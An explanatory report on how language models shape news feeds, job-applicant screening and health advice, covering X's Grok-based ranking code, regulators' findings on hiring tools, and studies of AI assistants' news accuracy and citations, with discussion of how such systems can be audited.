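# Language models in news ranking, job screening and medical advice, and the case for auditing them

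## How language models come to influence news, hiring and health decisions

A language model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that can write, score, sort or summarise text. People know these models best through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Companies also build them, and similar models, into other products, and the people affected may not know that a model is involved.

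In news, a model can rank items. A social network has far more posts than anyone will read, and a model's scores determine which appear at the top of the screen. In hiring, a model can turn a job application into a number or a category, which recruiters then work from. In health, a model can respond to a person's symptoms with a likely explanation and perhaps a suggestion about whether to see a doctor. These roles overlap in practice. A chatbot that answers a question about the day's news selects and summarises items as well as ordering them, and a list of applicants sorted by score is a ranking much like a feed.

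### How common these uses are

The broadest count of chatbot use for news comes from the annual Digital News Report (2026) of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. The polling firm YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the report. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% of people called chatbots their main source. Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe, and Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* noted that use did not rise in the UK or the US. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news and 33% ask whether a source is reliable, so a fair part of this use is closer to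 seeking advice than to receiving news.

The 10% covers only standalone chatbots. It excludes feeds and the AI summaries that Google and other search engines show with their results. In the same survey, social media and video networks are now the most widely used route to news, and most of them use algorithms to order what people see. Many more people therefore see news selected by algorithms than get it from a chatbot.

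AI use in hiring is harder to measure. SHRM, a membership body for human-resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. That includes tasks such as scheduling interviews and placing job adverts, so the share that screens applicants with AI must be lower. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in human resources. SHRM did not weight the answers to match employers at large, and it gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing software, found a higher rate of AI screening in its poll of 1,000 US hiring managers. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that 35% of them said their companies use AI to screen or rank applications.

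Neither poll represents US firms in general. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses a nationally representative survey but gives no figure for hiring. In that survey, 18% of firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Firms that screen applicants with AI are a subset of that 18%, so 35% is far too high for US firms in general, unless many managers don't recognise the AI in software they buy. The figure may be about right for large employers that get thousands of applications.

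The health figures are firmer, at least for the United States. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,480 adults online and by telephone in May 2026. It found that 29% use AI tools for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024, with a margin of error of three percentage points. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* describes an earlier poll of 1,343 adults, conducted in February and March, in which 29% said they had consulted AI about their physical health in the past year and 16% about their mental health. The two polls used different questions, so comparing them does not show a trend. In the earlier poll, 19% of users said the cost of seeing a doctor or other provider was a major reason for asking AI, and 18% said they had no regular provider, so some of these people may get advice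 only from a chatbot.

### General models and ranking models

Most current language models use a design called the transformer, a neural network that takes in a sequence of items and computes how each item relates to the others. In a general language model, the items are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next one. Repeating that prediction lets the model produce an essay, a list of possible diagnoses or a score out of five.

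Engineers can also train the same design on a different kind of sequence, such as the posts a person has recently liked, skipped or answered, to estimate the probability that the person will like another post. This produces a ranking model, which scores posts very quickly but cannot hold a conversation or summarise an article. The social network X orders its feed with a model of this kind, adapted from the language model Grok.

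Hiring software shows a similar split. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, contrasts general language models with older tools, which learn from applications people have already rated and predict how a person would rate the next one. A general model needs only a description of the task, so an employer with no useful records can start at once. When something goes wrong with an older tool, an investigator can at least ask whether the people who supplied the ratings were biased. A general model offers no such obvious starting point, because its tendencies come from an immense body of text and from later adjustments by its developer. The paper warns that any resulting discrimination is hard to predict.

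### One application, from upload to shortlist

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, based *Recruitment rewired* on evidence volunteered by more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its *Key findings* chapter gives the example of a company that received around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. An application to a scheme of that size could take the following route.

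The applicant uploads a CV and answers a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have the right to work in the UK. Recruiters call these "kill questions", because a wrong answer ends the application. The software applies a fixed rule to the answers, so this step doesn't need a model.

If the application is not rejected earlier, its text goes to a model. Gaebler and colleagues built a pipeline that shows how this step can work, using 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. As far as they know, the district itself does not use algorithms to evaluate applicants. They gave the model the job requirements, the applicant's CV and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. They asked it for a written summary of the candidate's qualifications, ratings from 1 to 5 on experience, professionalism and fit, and an overall recommendation from "definitely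 do not hire" to "definitely hire". Such general instructions do not specify how much weight to give a year of experience relative to a polished interview answer, so that weighting depends on the model's own computation.

Next, somebody picks a cut-off. This choice is separate from the scoring, and it matters because cut-offs of 4 and 5 produce different shortlists from the same scores.

Finally, a hiring manager opens a dashboard, looks at the scores and selects who goes forward. Employers told the ICO that this step kept a human in charge, but *Meaningful human involvement*, another chapter of the ICO's report, casts doubt on that. ICO staff frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, so for those candidates the manager was "rubber-stamping" the score or not stepping in at all. This is plausible because reading 10,000 applications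 at three minutes each would take 500 hours, and saving that time is a major reason employers buy the tool.

An applicant submits a form and later receives an email. The employer normally does not disclose the summary, the ratings, the cut-off, the applicant's place in the list, or whether anyone opened the application.

So within one hiring round, a model's score can influence a person's choice among the top candidates, while for those at the bottom the score may be the decision. UK data protection law has special safeguards for solely automated decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement. These can include rejections as well as hires, since the ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* counts shortlisting, recommending for interview and rejecting as recruitment decisions. Kill questions don't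 count as solely automated decisions, because they apply a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate.

The ICO concluded that many of the employers were likely relying on solely automated decisions, and that some of these employers believed their tools only supported a human's choice. The evidence is limited because the ICO did not carry out a formal investigation or study what happened to applicants. But employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably not the most careless, so the problem may well be worse elsewhere.

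Language models control the outcome more directly in news ranking than in hiring, and less directly in medical advice. The model's scores and the company's rules determine the order of each person's news feed without an editor's approval, and the reader only chooses what to open. A person who asks a model for medical advice still decides whether to go to hospital, so the model's influence depends on how much that person believes the answer.

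### Who knows what

A language model usually reaches the people it affects through several organisations. The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, trains the model. The vendor builds a product on it, such as software for handling job applications. The deployer, which in hiring is the employer, uses that product on people.

Each organisation involved normally knows something the others do not. The developer knows how it trained the model and how the model performed on general tests, but it seldom knows which employers are using the model to score applicants or whom they rejected. The vendor knows what instructions its product sends to the model and how the product turns the reply into a score. Many vendors rent the model over the internet and so cannot examine its internal workings.

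The employer knows the job, the scores and, eventually, how well the people it hired performed. It could check whether the tool favours one group, but many of the employers that spoke to the ICO had not fully assessed this. A few regularly reviewed their outcomes for bias and made sure that the tool's developer had tested for fairness. Employers may also be unaware of their legal duties. In US states with laws on AI in employment, 57% of the human-resources staff that SHRM surveyed did not know about those laws.

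Applicants know the least about how they are screened. Most of the privacy notices that the ICO reviewed were too general for candidates to learn how an employer was processing their information, and some employers referred them to another company's privacy policy. Many employers had a standard procedure for contesting a decision, but an applicant who wants to use it has only a single rejection to go on, which is compatible with almost any explanation.

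Blame is hard to assign when knowledge is scattered like this. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Auditing Large Language Models* that it was unresolved how to divide responsibility between those who supply a model and those who build on it. The outcome of a lawsuit against the hiring-software vendor Workday now depends on a closely related question. The chain can also be much shorter. When someone asks ChatGPT about chest pain, OpenAI is the developer, vendor and deployer, and the person affected is also the user.

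### Reasoning and audits

Suppose a pipeline like the Texas one gives an applicant a 3 and comments that she has solid experience but shows little sign of leadership. That comment is the model's stated reasoning, the explanation or chain of thought that it writes out. Its internal reasoning is the computation that produced the 3, whether or not the comment describes it. If the applicant's name lowered the score, that effect is part of the internal reasoning even though the comment doesn't mention her name.

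Activations are the internal numbers a model computes while it processes a text. One pattern of activations might be strong when a CV suggests the applicant is a woman and weak when it suggests a man. A ranking model that outputs only probabilities also has activations, but it produces no written reasoning to check.

An audit is a structured test of a system against a stated requirement, with a reported result. For example, an audit might check whether a hiring tool gives the same scores to men and women with the same qualifications. Mökander and colleagues add that the auditor should be independent, and they distinguish audits of the company that supplies a model, the model before release, and applications built on it. In hiring, the employer's cut-off score and the vendor's instructions exist only in the application, so a model that passes its developer's tests can still produce an unfair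 shortlist.

In a black-box audit, the auditor only sends inputs and studies outputs, for instance by submitting a thousand applications and comparing the scores. In a white-box audit, the auditor also reads or changes the model's activations or its weights, the numbers set in training. An auditor might suppress the activation pattern associated with women and see whether the scores change. A developer can run both kinds of audit on its own model. Vendors that rent access to a model and outside researchers can usually run only black-box audits, unless the developer has published the weights or grants special access.

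The paired test is a black-box method that compares two inputs differing in one feature, such as the same CV with "Mr" and with "Ms". Social scientists have used it on human employers for at least fifty years, usually calling it a correspondence experiment. Gaebler and colleagues changed names, pronouns and similar signals to make eight versions of each real teaching application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They did this because a plain comparison of groups is ambiguous. If women in the real pool score higher than men, the model may favour women, or the women who applied may be better qualified. Qualifications are identical across versions of one application, so a consistent gap in the scores must come from the changed signals. A paired test cannot show whether the scores are related to good teaching, and it will miss a bias tied to a feature the researchers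 did not vary.

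## How X ranks posts with a model built on Grok

X, formerly Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022, opens on its "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts readers follow with posts from accounts they don't. A ranking model largely determines the order. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X published the current system's code on 20 January 2026. X added larger releases in May and August. No other major social network has published any of its ranking code, so X offers the best view of how a social network selects and ranks posts.

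### From a few thousand posts to 35

When someone opens the app, the system first fetches their recent likes, replies and other actions, along with the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, mainly from two sources that X calls Thunder and Phoenix Retrieval in the description accompanying its May release (X, 2026). Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from followed accounts.

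Phoenix Retrieval searches the rest of X. One neural network turns the reader's history into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals.

Simple rules then remove duplicates, old posts, the reader's own posts, posts from blocked or muted accounts, posts with muted keywords and posts the reader has already seen.

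The remaining candidates go to the ranker, which is also part of Phoenix. For each post, it estimates the probability that this reader will like it, reply, repost it, mark it "not interested", block the author, report it, and so on. The May description lists 15 predictions. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside reading of the August code, counts about sixty, some of them durations, such as how many seconds the reader will spend on the post.

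The ranker scores each candidate post against the reader's history but cannot compare it with the other candidates. Because a post's score doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, X can store and reuse it. According to JOPR, a reader who refreshes within three minutes may get a feed drawn from the same scored posts.

### How the score works

The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed number and adds up the results:

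Score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + … + wₙ × P(actionₙ)

The fixed numbers that X calls weights are constants in a configuration file that anyone can read, and they are separate from the trained weights inside the ranker. Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

X often changes the weights it gives to user actions when ranking posts. In the August code, JOPR found weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. An outside reading of the code in early December found 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested", with a report still at −234.

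In this example, two posts compete for a place in one reader's feed. Post A is a calm one from an account the reader follows, and post B is a provocative one from a stranger. The probabilities below are invented, and the example uses only four of the model's predictions. The reply weight is from August and the other weights are from December.

| Action | Scoring weight | Post A: probability | Post A: contribution | Post B: probability | Post B: contribution |
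|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 10% | +0.071 | 4% | +0.028 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | +0.050 | 4% | +0.200 |
| Not interested | −55.72 | 0.1% | −0.056 | 0.2% | −0.111 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| **Total** | | | **0.042** | | **0.070** |

Post B ranks higher because of its expected replies, even though this reader is less than half as likely to like it and twice as likely to report it.

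JOPR explains that the formula uses the chance that a particular reader will report or like a post, not the number of reports or likes the post has received. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be large to affect the score at all. After the August release, some people mistakenly divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes.

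The system then adjusts the total. JOPR found that posts from strangers keep 75% of their score, which lowers post B to 0.053, still in the lead. Replies and reposts from followed accounts also keep 75%. For original posts, X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 when the author and the reader follow each other. If post A's author and the reader did, its score would rise to 0.192, well above post B's.

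Other adjustments add variety. An author's second post in the feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44% and the fourth 34%. Later posts keep less, but never below 25%. These figures fit the rule 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of posts by that author ranked higher. Another step penalises posts that closely resemble others in the ranked set. The system can also lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place.

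The system selects the top 50 posts, then removes any that it isn't allowed to show. The reader gets only 35 posts, so the extra 15 leave room for removals. The rules are stricter for posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow, so an account's followers may see a post that the system withholds from everyone else. Finally, X inserts advertisements and may move ordinary posts so that the advertisements appear next to suitable posts.

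### Which parts of the system are Grok

Grok is the language model of xAI, Musk's AI company, and people know it mainly as a chatbot. X adapted the transformer code for its ranker from Grok-1, a version that xAI had released openly. X's description does not mention any reuse of Grok-1's trained weights.

The ranker learns from what people did with earlier posts. X offers a miniature version for download, with two transformer layers. It is useful for seeing how the ranker works, but it does not order the live feed.

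X probably uses a language model in the everyday sense elsewhere, in Grox. This service, added in the May release, detects spam, sorts posts into categories and enforces X's content policies. X doesn't name the model behind Grox in its description. But *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous review of the August release, lists Grox's prompts among the omissions, and prompts are written instructions for a general language model. That fits reports that Grok itself labels posts.

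In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's explanation in the code, the ranking ignores predicted replies to a post with the reply label. With that label, post B would lose the 0.200 it gets from predicted replies, and its score would fall to −0.130 before any other adjustment. The rule may not be live yet, because one of the switches that control it is missing from the public code.

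Grok's influence is therefore narrower than the phrase "Grok-based feed" suggests, but also less visible. Only X knows the instructions its labeller uses to recognise reply bait, whereas the scoring weight of a reply is public.

### What the published code leaves hidden

Twitter first published ranking code in 2023. The formula was readable enough for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* to conclude that negative feedback counted heavily and that users could improve their feeds by giving more of it.

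Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, argued in January that the new release is less transparent than it looks. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, he points out that earlier code showed a preference for Musk's posts. Such preferences can now be part of the trained model, where people reading the code cannot see them.

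If a programmer wrote a line that doubled the score of one politician's posts, anyone who read the file could find it. But if the politician's posts attract many angry replies, the ranker learns to predict more replies to similar posts, and the formula rewards those predicted replies, so the posts rise. No line of code mentions politics, and perhaps nobody at X intended the result. X reports that it has removed every hand-made feature and most rules of thumb from the system.

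Wiedemann also asserts that the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform, and that this gives X the right-wing slant Musk wants. The mechanism is plausible, but the code cannot confirm that the live model has learned this, so evidence has to come from the feeds themselves. A related objection was that the scoring weights were missing in January, but it is weaker now because X published them in August.

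Large gaps remain. *What's missing* lists the ranker's live trained weights, the method for building a reader's action history, the advertising auction and several severity cut-offs, which X replaced with the dummy value 9.99. An outsider can therefore see that the August formula gave a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like, but not which posts the live ranker predicts people will reply to.

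X defends its openness partly by claiming to do more than its competitors. By the time researchers criticised the January release, Musk had already called the algorithm "dumb" but said the public could watch X try to improve it, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Musk also promised new code every four weeks with notes for developers, according to *Elon Musk's X to open source new algorithm in seven days*, a Reuters story on LexisNexis.

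The August release made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch, in remarks that Slashdot reproduced, that people can run some of the systems outside the company. X also began offering an "Under the Hood" page, where some users can check whether its ranking systems have affected their account or posts.

*馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (TechNews, 2026) reports a larger promise that Musk made on 15 July. X is to open its entire codebase after a security review and invite third parties to verify that the running system matches the public code. That check would matter because published files prove little if X runs different code. But it would not show what the ranker has learned. To learn that, reviewers would need access to the live model so they could run paired tests, such as changing only a post's author and comparing the predicted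 replies. Reading the answer directly from the trained weights is much harder.

The Knight First Amendment Institute warned in 2023 that people could use a published formula to game the ranking. Giving replies a high weight encourages people to write posts just to get replies, and X now has labels for such posts.

### What the feed promotes and how it affects opinions

Several research teams have studied the feed without X's help, but they collected their data before X switched to the Grok-based ranker. Their results apply to the new ranker only as far as it behaves like the old one. Both order posts largely by predicted engagement.

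Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked whether the feed favours posts that express its readers' own values. They recruited 715 US users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension recorded each person's For You feed and the posts available from the accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgements labelled how strongly the posts expressed each of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and protection of nature. The researchers used these labels to estimate which values made an available post more likely to appear in the For You feed.

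The researchers compared the results with each person's stated values, using a rank correlation that runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, at 0.30. The feed's selection from those posts correlated negatively with their values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. A preregistered replication gave −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The result for Democrats is therefore fairly solid, while the correlation for Republicans is close to zero.

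Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead the system to show people posts that conflict with their values. People's likes and reposts correlated with their values (0.22 to 0.41), but Democrats' replies did not (−0.07). According to documentation from 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If people reply to argue with posts they dislike, the system will learn to show them more such posts, which will draw more replies.

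There is little direct evidence for this loop. The engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 participants. Only 6.8% of actions were replies, or about 65 replies if both figures describe the same set. The researchers call for a causal test.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, provided better support for the loop, at least in the older system. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a reply in which Bier conceded that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait and that angry replies led people to see more of it. But Bier said this was no longer true, and that in July X had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by a factor of about ten.

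According to JOPR's reading, the August code makes a smaller change, in which X adds 15 to a weight of 5, which quadruples it. The change could still help, because friends' posts would displace strangers' posts. But the tenfold reduction is X's own figure, and replies to strangers still earned far more than likes.

Readers do not seem to want this kind of selection. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based timeline with a reverse-chronological one. Users only slightly preferred the tweets in the engagement-based timeline, and they were less likely to prefer the political tweets it selected. Those tweets tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side.

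In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the feed changes users' minds. During the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed 4,965 of them at the end.

Switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right among the roughly 1,200 people who had previously used the chronological one. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. A combined index of all the policy and current-affairs questions showed a small but clear rise of 0.12 standard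 deviations. Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. People whose algorithm was switched on began to follow conservative activists, and those who leave the algorithmic feed still see posts from such accounts in the chronological one. This would also explain earlier null results on Facebook and Instagram.

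This explanation may be incomplete, because the contrast between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off could partly reflect differences between the two groups of users. Only 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed, which users must actively choose, and they may differ from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. Comparisons within each group remain sound because the researchers assigned feeds at random.

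The experiment also compared the sources of the first 100 posts that some participants saw in each feed. News organisations supplied about 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from about 22% to 27%. For people who rely on X to follow events, that is a large change in where their information comes from, whether or not it changes their opinions.

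A third experiment changed the ranking itself. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025, describes a ten-day trial with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and software moved those posts up or down in participants' feeds in real time.

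Seeing more of this material made people feel about two points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing less made them feel about two points warmer. The researchers detected no difference in this effect between the parties.

Gauthier and colleagues had found no effect on the same kind of hostility, but the two results are compatible. Their study compared whole feeds, which differ in many ways at once, while the re-ranking experiment changed only how much hostile material people saw. The two-point shift is modest, but it came from ten days of reordering. The language model in that experiment read and labelled posts, much as Grox does for X. The choice of labels and how the ranking uses them can therefore affect how people feel about their opponents.

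### Duties under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to examine what their systems do and limit the harm, but it has no rule about which posts should come first. Bellissens' *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026) explains that Articles 34 and 35 require X to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of its services. X must also submit a separate risk assessment before it deploys Grok functions that could critically change those risks, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026).

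Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, and Article 37 requires them to pay for a yearly independent audit. Article 40(12) gives researchers a right to access public data.

The European Commission, which enforces these duties for the largest platforms, opened proceedings against X in December 2023. Two years later it fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users and that its archive of advertisements was too opaque and unreliable (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). It also found that X had failed to give researchers effective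 access to public data, according to the law journal eucrim. X had to submit corrective measures by set deadlines or risk further penalties.

None of those breaches concerned the order of posts, but the one about data access is still relevant because outside researchers need data to study ranking. Gauthier and colleagues note that working without X left them with a smaller sample, and that they had to rely on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed.

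On 26 January 2026, six days after X published the new ranker's code, the European Commission announced a new investigation into Grok's functions on X and extended its investigation from 2023 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). The extended investigation covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of its recommender systems, including the switch to a Grok-based one. At that point the Commission had made no finding on the feed itself.

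LexisNexis reports that earlier that month the Commission had also extended an order requiring X to keep documents about its algorithms until the end of 2026. Internal records could show details missing from the public code, such as what data X trained the ranker on and what tests it ran before the switch.

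## What AI assistants do to the news they select and summarise

X's ranker orders posts that other people wrote. An assistant such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot or Perplexity both selects stories and writes the text the reader sees, so it can leave a story out or get it wrong.

### From question to answer

If someone asks an AI assistant how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, its model may answer from what it learned in training, but for recent events it usually searches the web. It turns the question into one or more search queries, perhaps adding a date. A search engine returns pages, and software passes text from some of them to the model. The model condenses that text into an answer and adds links to some of the pages.

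Each step leaves something out. A query in English mostly finds pages in English. The search may miss publishers that block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The model may use only three of ten pages, and it may keep a number but drop its caveat. Ordinary search results show the headlines of pages the reader doesn't open, but an assistant's answer usually gives no sign of the pages the system left out.

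In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of what models read goes uncited. They used about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025, collected by LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question. Perplexity's models typically read about ten relevant pages and cited three to five of them. Gemini models gave no clickable source in 92% of answers, and in 34% the logs showed no search. OpenAI's models appeared to cite nearly everything they read, but the researchers suspect that OpenAI trims its logs to the pages its models cite. If so, even researchers with the logs could not tell which pages those models had read but not cited.

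Few readers follow the links that AI assistants give them. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. Carragher (2026) quotes a lower estimate in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, of about one click for every twenty links.

### The EBU and BBC study

The most detailed evidence on the quality of these answers comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Journalists at the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on several criteria.

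They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%.

| Significant issue | All answers | Range across broadcasters | By assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | 26–67% | Perplexity 30%, ChatGPT 36%, Copilot 37%, Gemini 76% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14–51% | Perplexity 15%, Copilot 15%, ChatGPT 24%, Gemini 72% |
| Accuracy, including quotes | 20% | 8–40% | All between 18% and 22% |
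| Missing context | 14% | 4–24% | Copilot 23%, the others about 10% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1–17% | All between 6% and 8% |
| Added opinion that readers could attribute to the broadcaster* | 6% | 2–15% | Gemini highest, at 11% |

*Share of the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's content.

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure. The rate for the other three assistants is about 34%. In 54% of its answers, Gemini named a broadcaster as the source but linked to a different outlet or to nothing. The test's wording may have encouraged this. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini named the requested source without using it. Ordinary users seldom phrase questions that way, so Gemini's 76% rate may overstate the problem in everyday use.

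The instruction poorly explains the accuracy errors, which were about equally common in all four assistants. In late May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope. Copilot also gave the date of his death in the same answer. Of the answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations, and some quotations were made up.

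Some errors came only from shortening the source. ChatGPT's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT was that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source it cited, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, and they found an effect in 25 of those. The answer left out the 29, so climate change appeared to have affected 11% of the events studied instead of 86%.

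The study's design favoured the assistants in some ways. The broadcasters lifted their blocks on AI crawlers for the test, avoided trick questions and chose the questions well in advance, which kept out most breaking news. But the judges worked for organisations with a stake in the result, and at least one of those organisations, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI. The study also did not apply the same grading to ordinary search results or the broadcasters' own articles, so it cannot show whether people would be better informed without an assistant. The 45% is best read as the share of answers that fell short of a public broadcaster's editorial standards, since closer to 20% had serious factual errors.

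### Whether newer assistants do better

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and its own results had improved by the second round. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. Accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, with no improvement for ChatGPT or Perplexity. The samples were small (362 and 237 answers). The second round used free versions, while the first used some paid ones, which if anything makes the improvement more impressive.

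The EBU does not appear to have repeated the full study with 2026 models. The nearest substitute is a test by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reporting in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0%.

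Gemini's move from last place to first is less dramatic than it looks, because the EBU mainly criticised its links, whereas this test scored only whether a model picked the right option. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, which may have helped it slightly. Real users do not give a model five options, and when the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, scores fell by 11–13% for the best systems and 16–17% on average.

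Accuracy was still lower in Hindi (79%) than in the other languages (89–91%). When the researchers added a subtle false detail to a question, models that had scored 88–96% on sound questions scored between 19% and 70%. The worst of them accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

AI assistants handled false premises better in a journalistic test in August 2026. The US public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the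 stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The two results can both be right, because a search will find published rebuttals of well-known propaganda but not of a wrong date in one person's question.

Models also seem to do well when the reader has already picked the article. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) tested the summaries that browsers such as Chrome and Comet produce of political news from 15 outlets across the political spectrum, and reached the conclusion in its title. This fits with Suzgun and colleagues' finding that over 70% of mistakes came from retrieving the wrong page or failing to retrieve a relevant one. When a model had the right page, it almost always extracted the right answer. So the choice of pages now probably matters more to accuracy than the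 summarising does.

### Which outlets the assistants cite

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,000 citations from real conversations between March and May 2025, of which 9% were to news outlets. Each company's models cited a different set of outlets most often. Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations and the Associated Press another 12.2%. OpenAI's top 20 outlets accounted for 67.3% of its news citations, compared with 31.9% for Google's and 28.5% for Perplexity's.

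News audiences are also concentrated, so Carragher compared citations with web traffic, measuring both with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the outlets' percentage shares. Four outlets with 25% each give an index of 2,500, while one with 70% and three with 10% each give 5,200. In the median country, citations were more concentrated than traffic for all five assistants measured, by a factor of 1.23 for Grok, 1.35 for ChatGPT and 2.08 for Gemini. The most-cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries.

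These ratios partly reflect the format, because an answer has room for only a few links. Ordinary search is a fairer comparison in that respect. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that 80% of AI answers had fewer than ten distinct links, but that links overall were spread slightly more evenly across websites than in ordinary search results. AI search may therefore show one reader fewer sources without reducing the range that readers see as a group.

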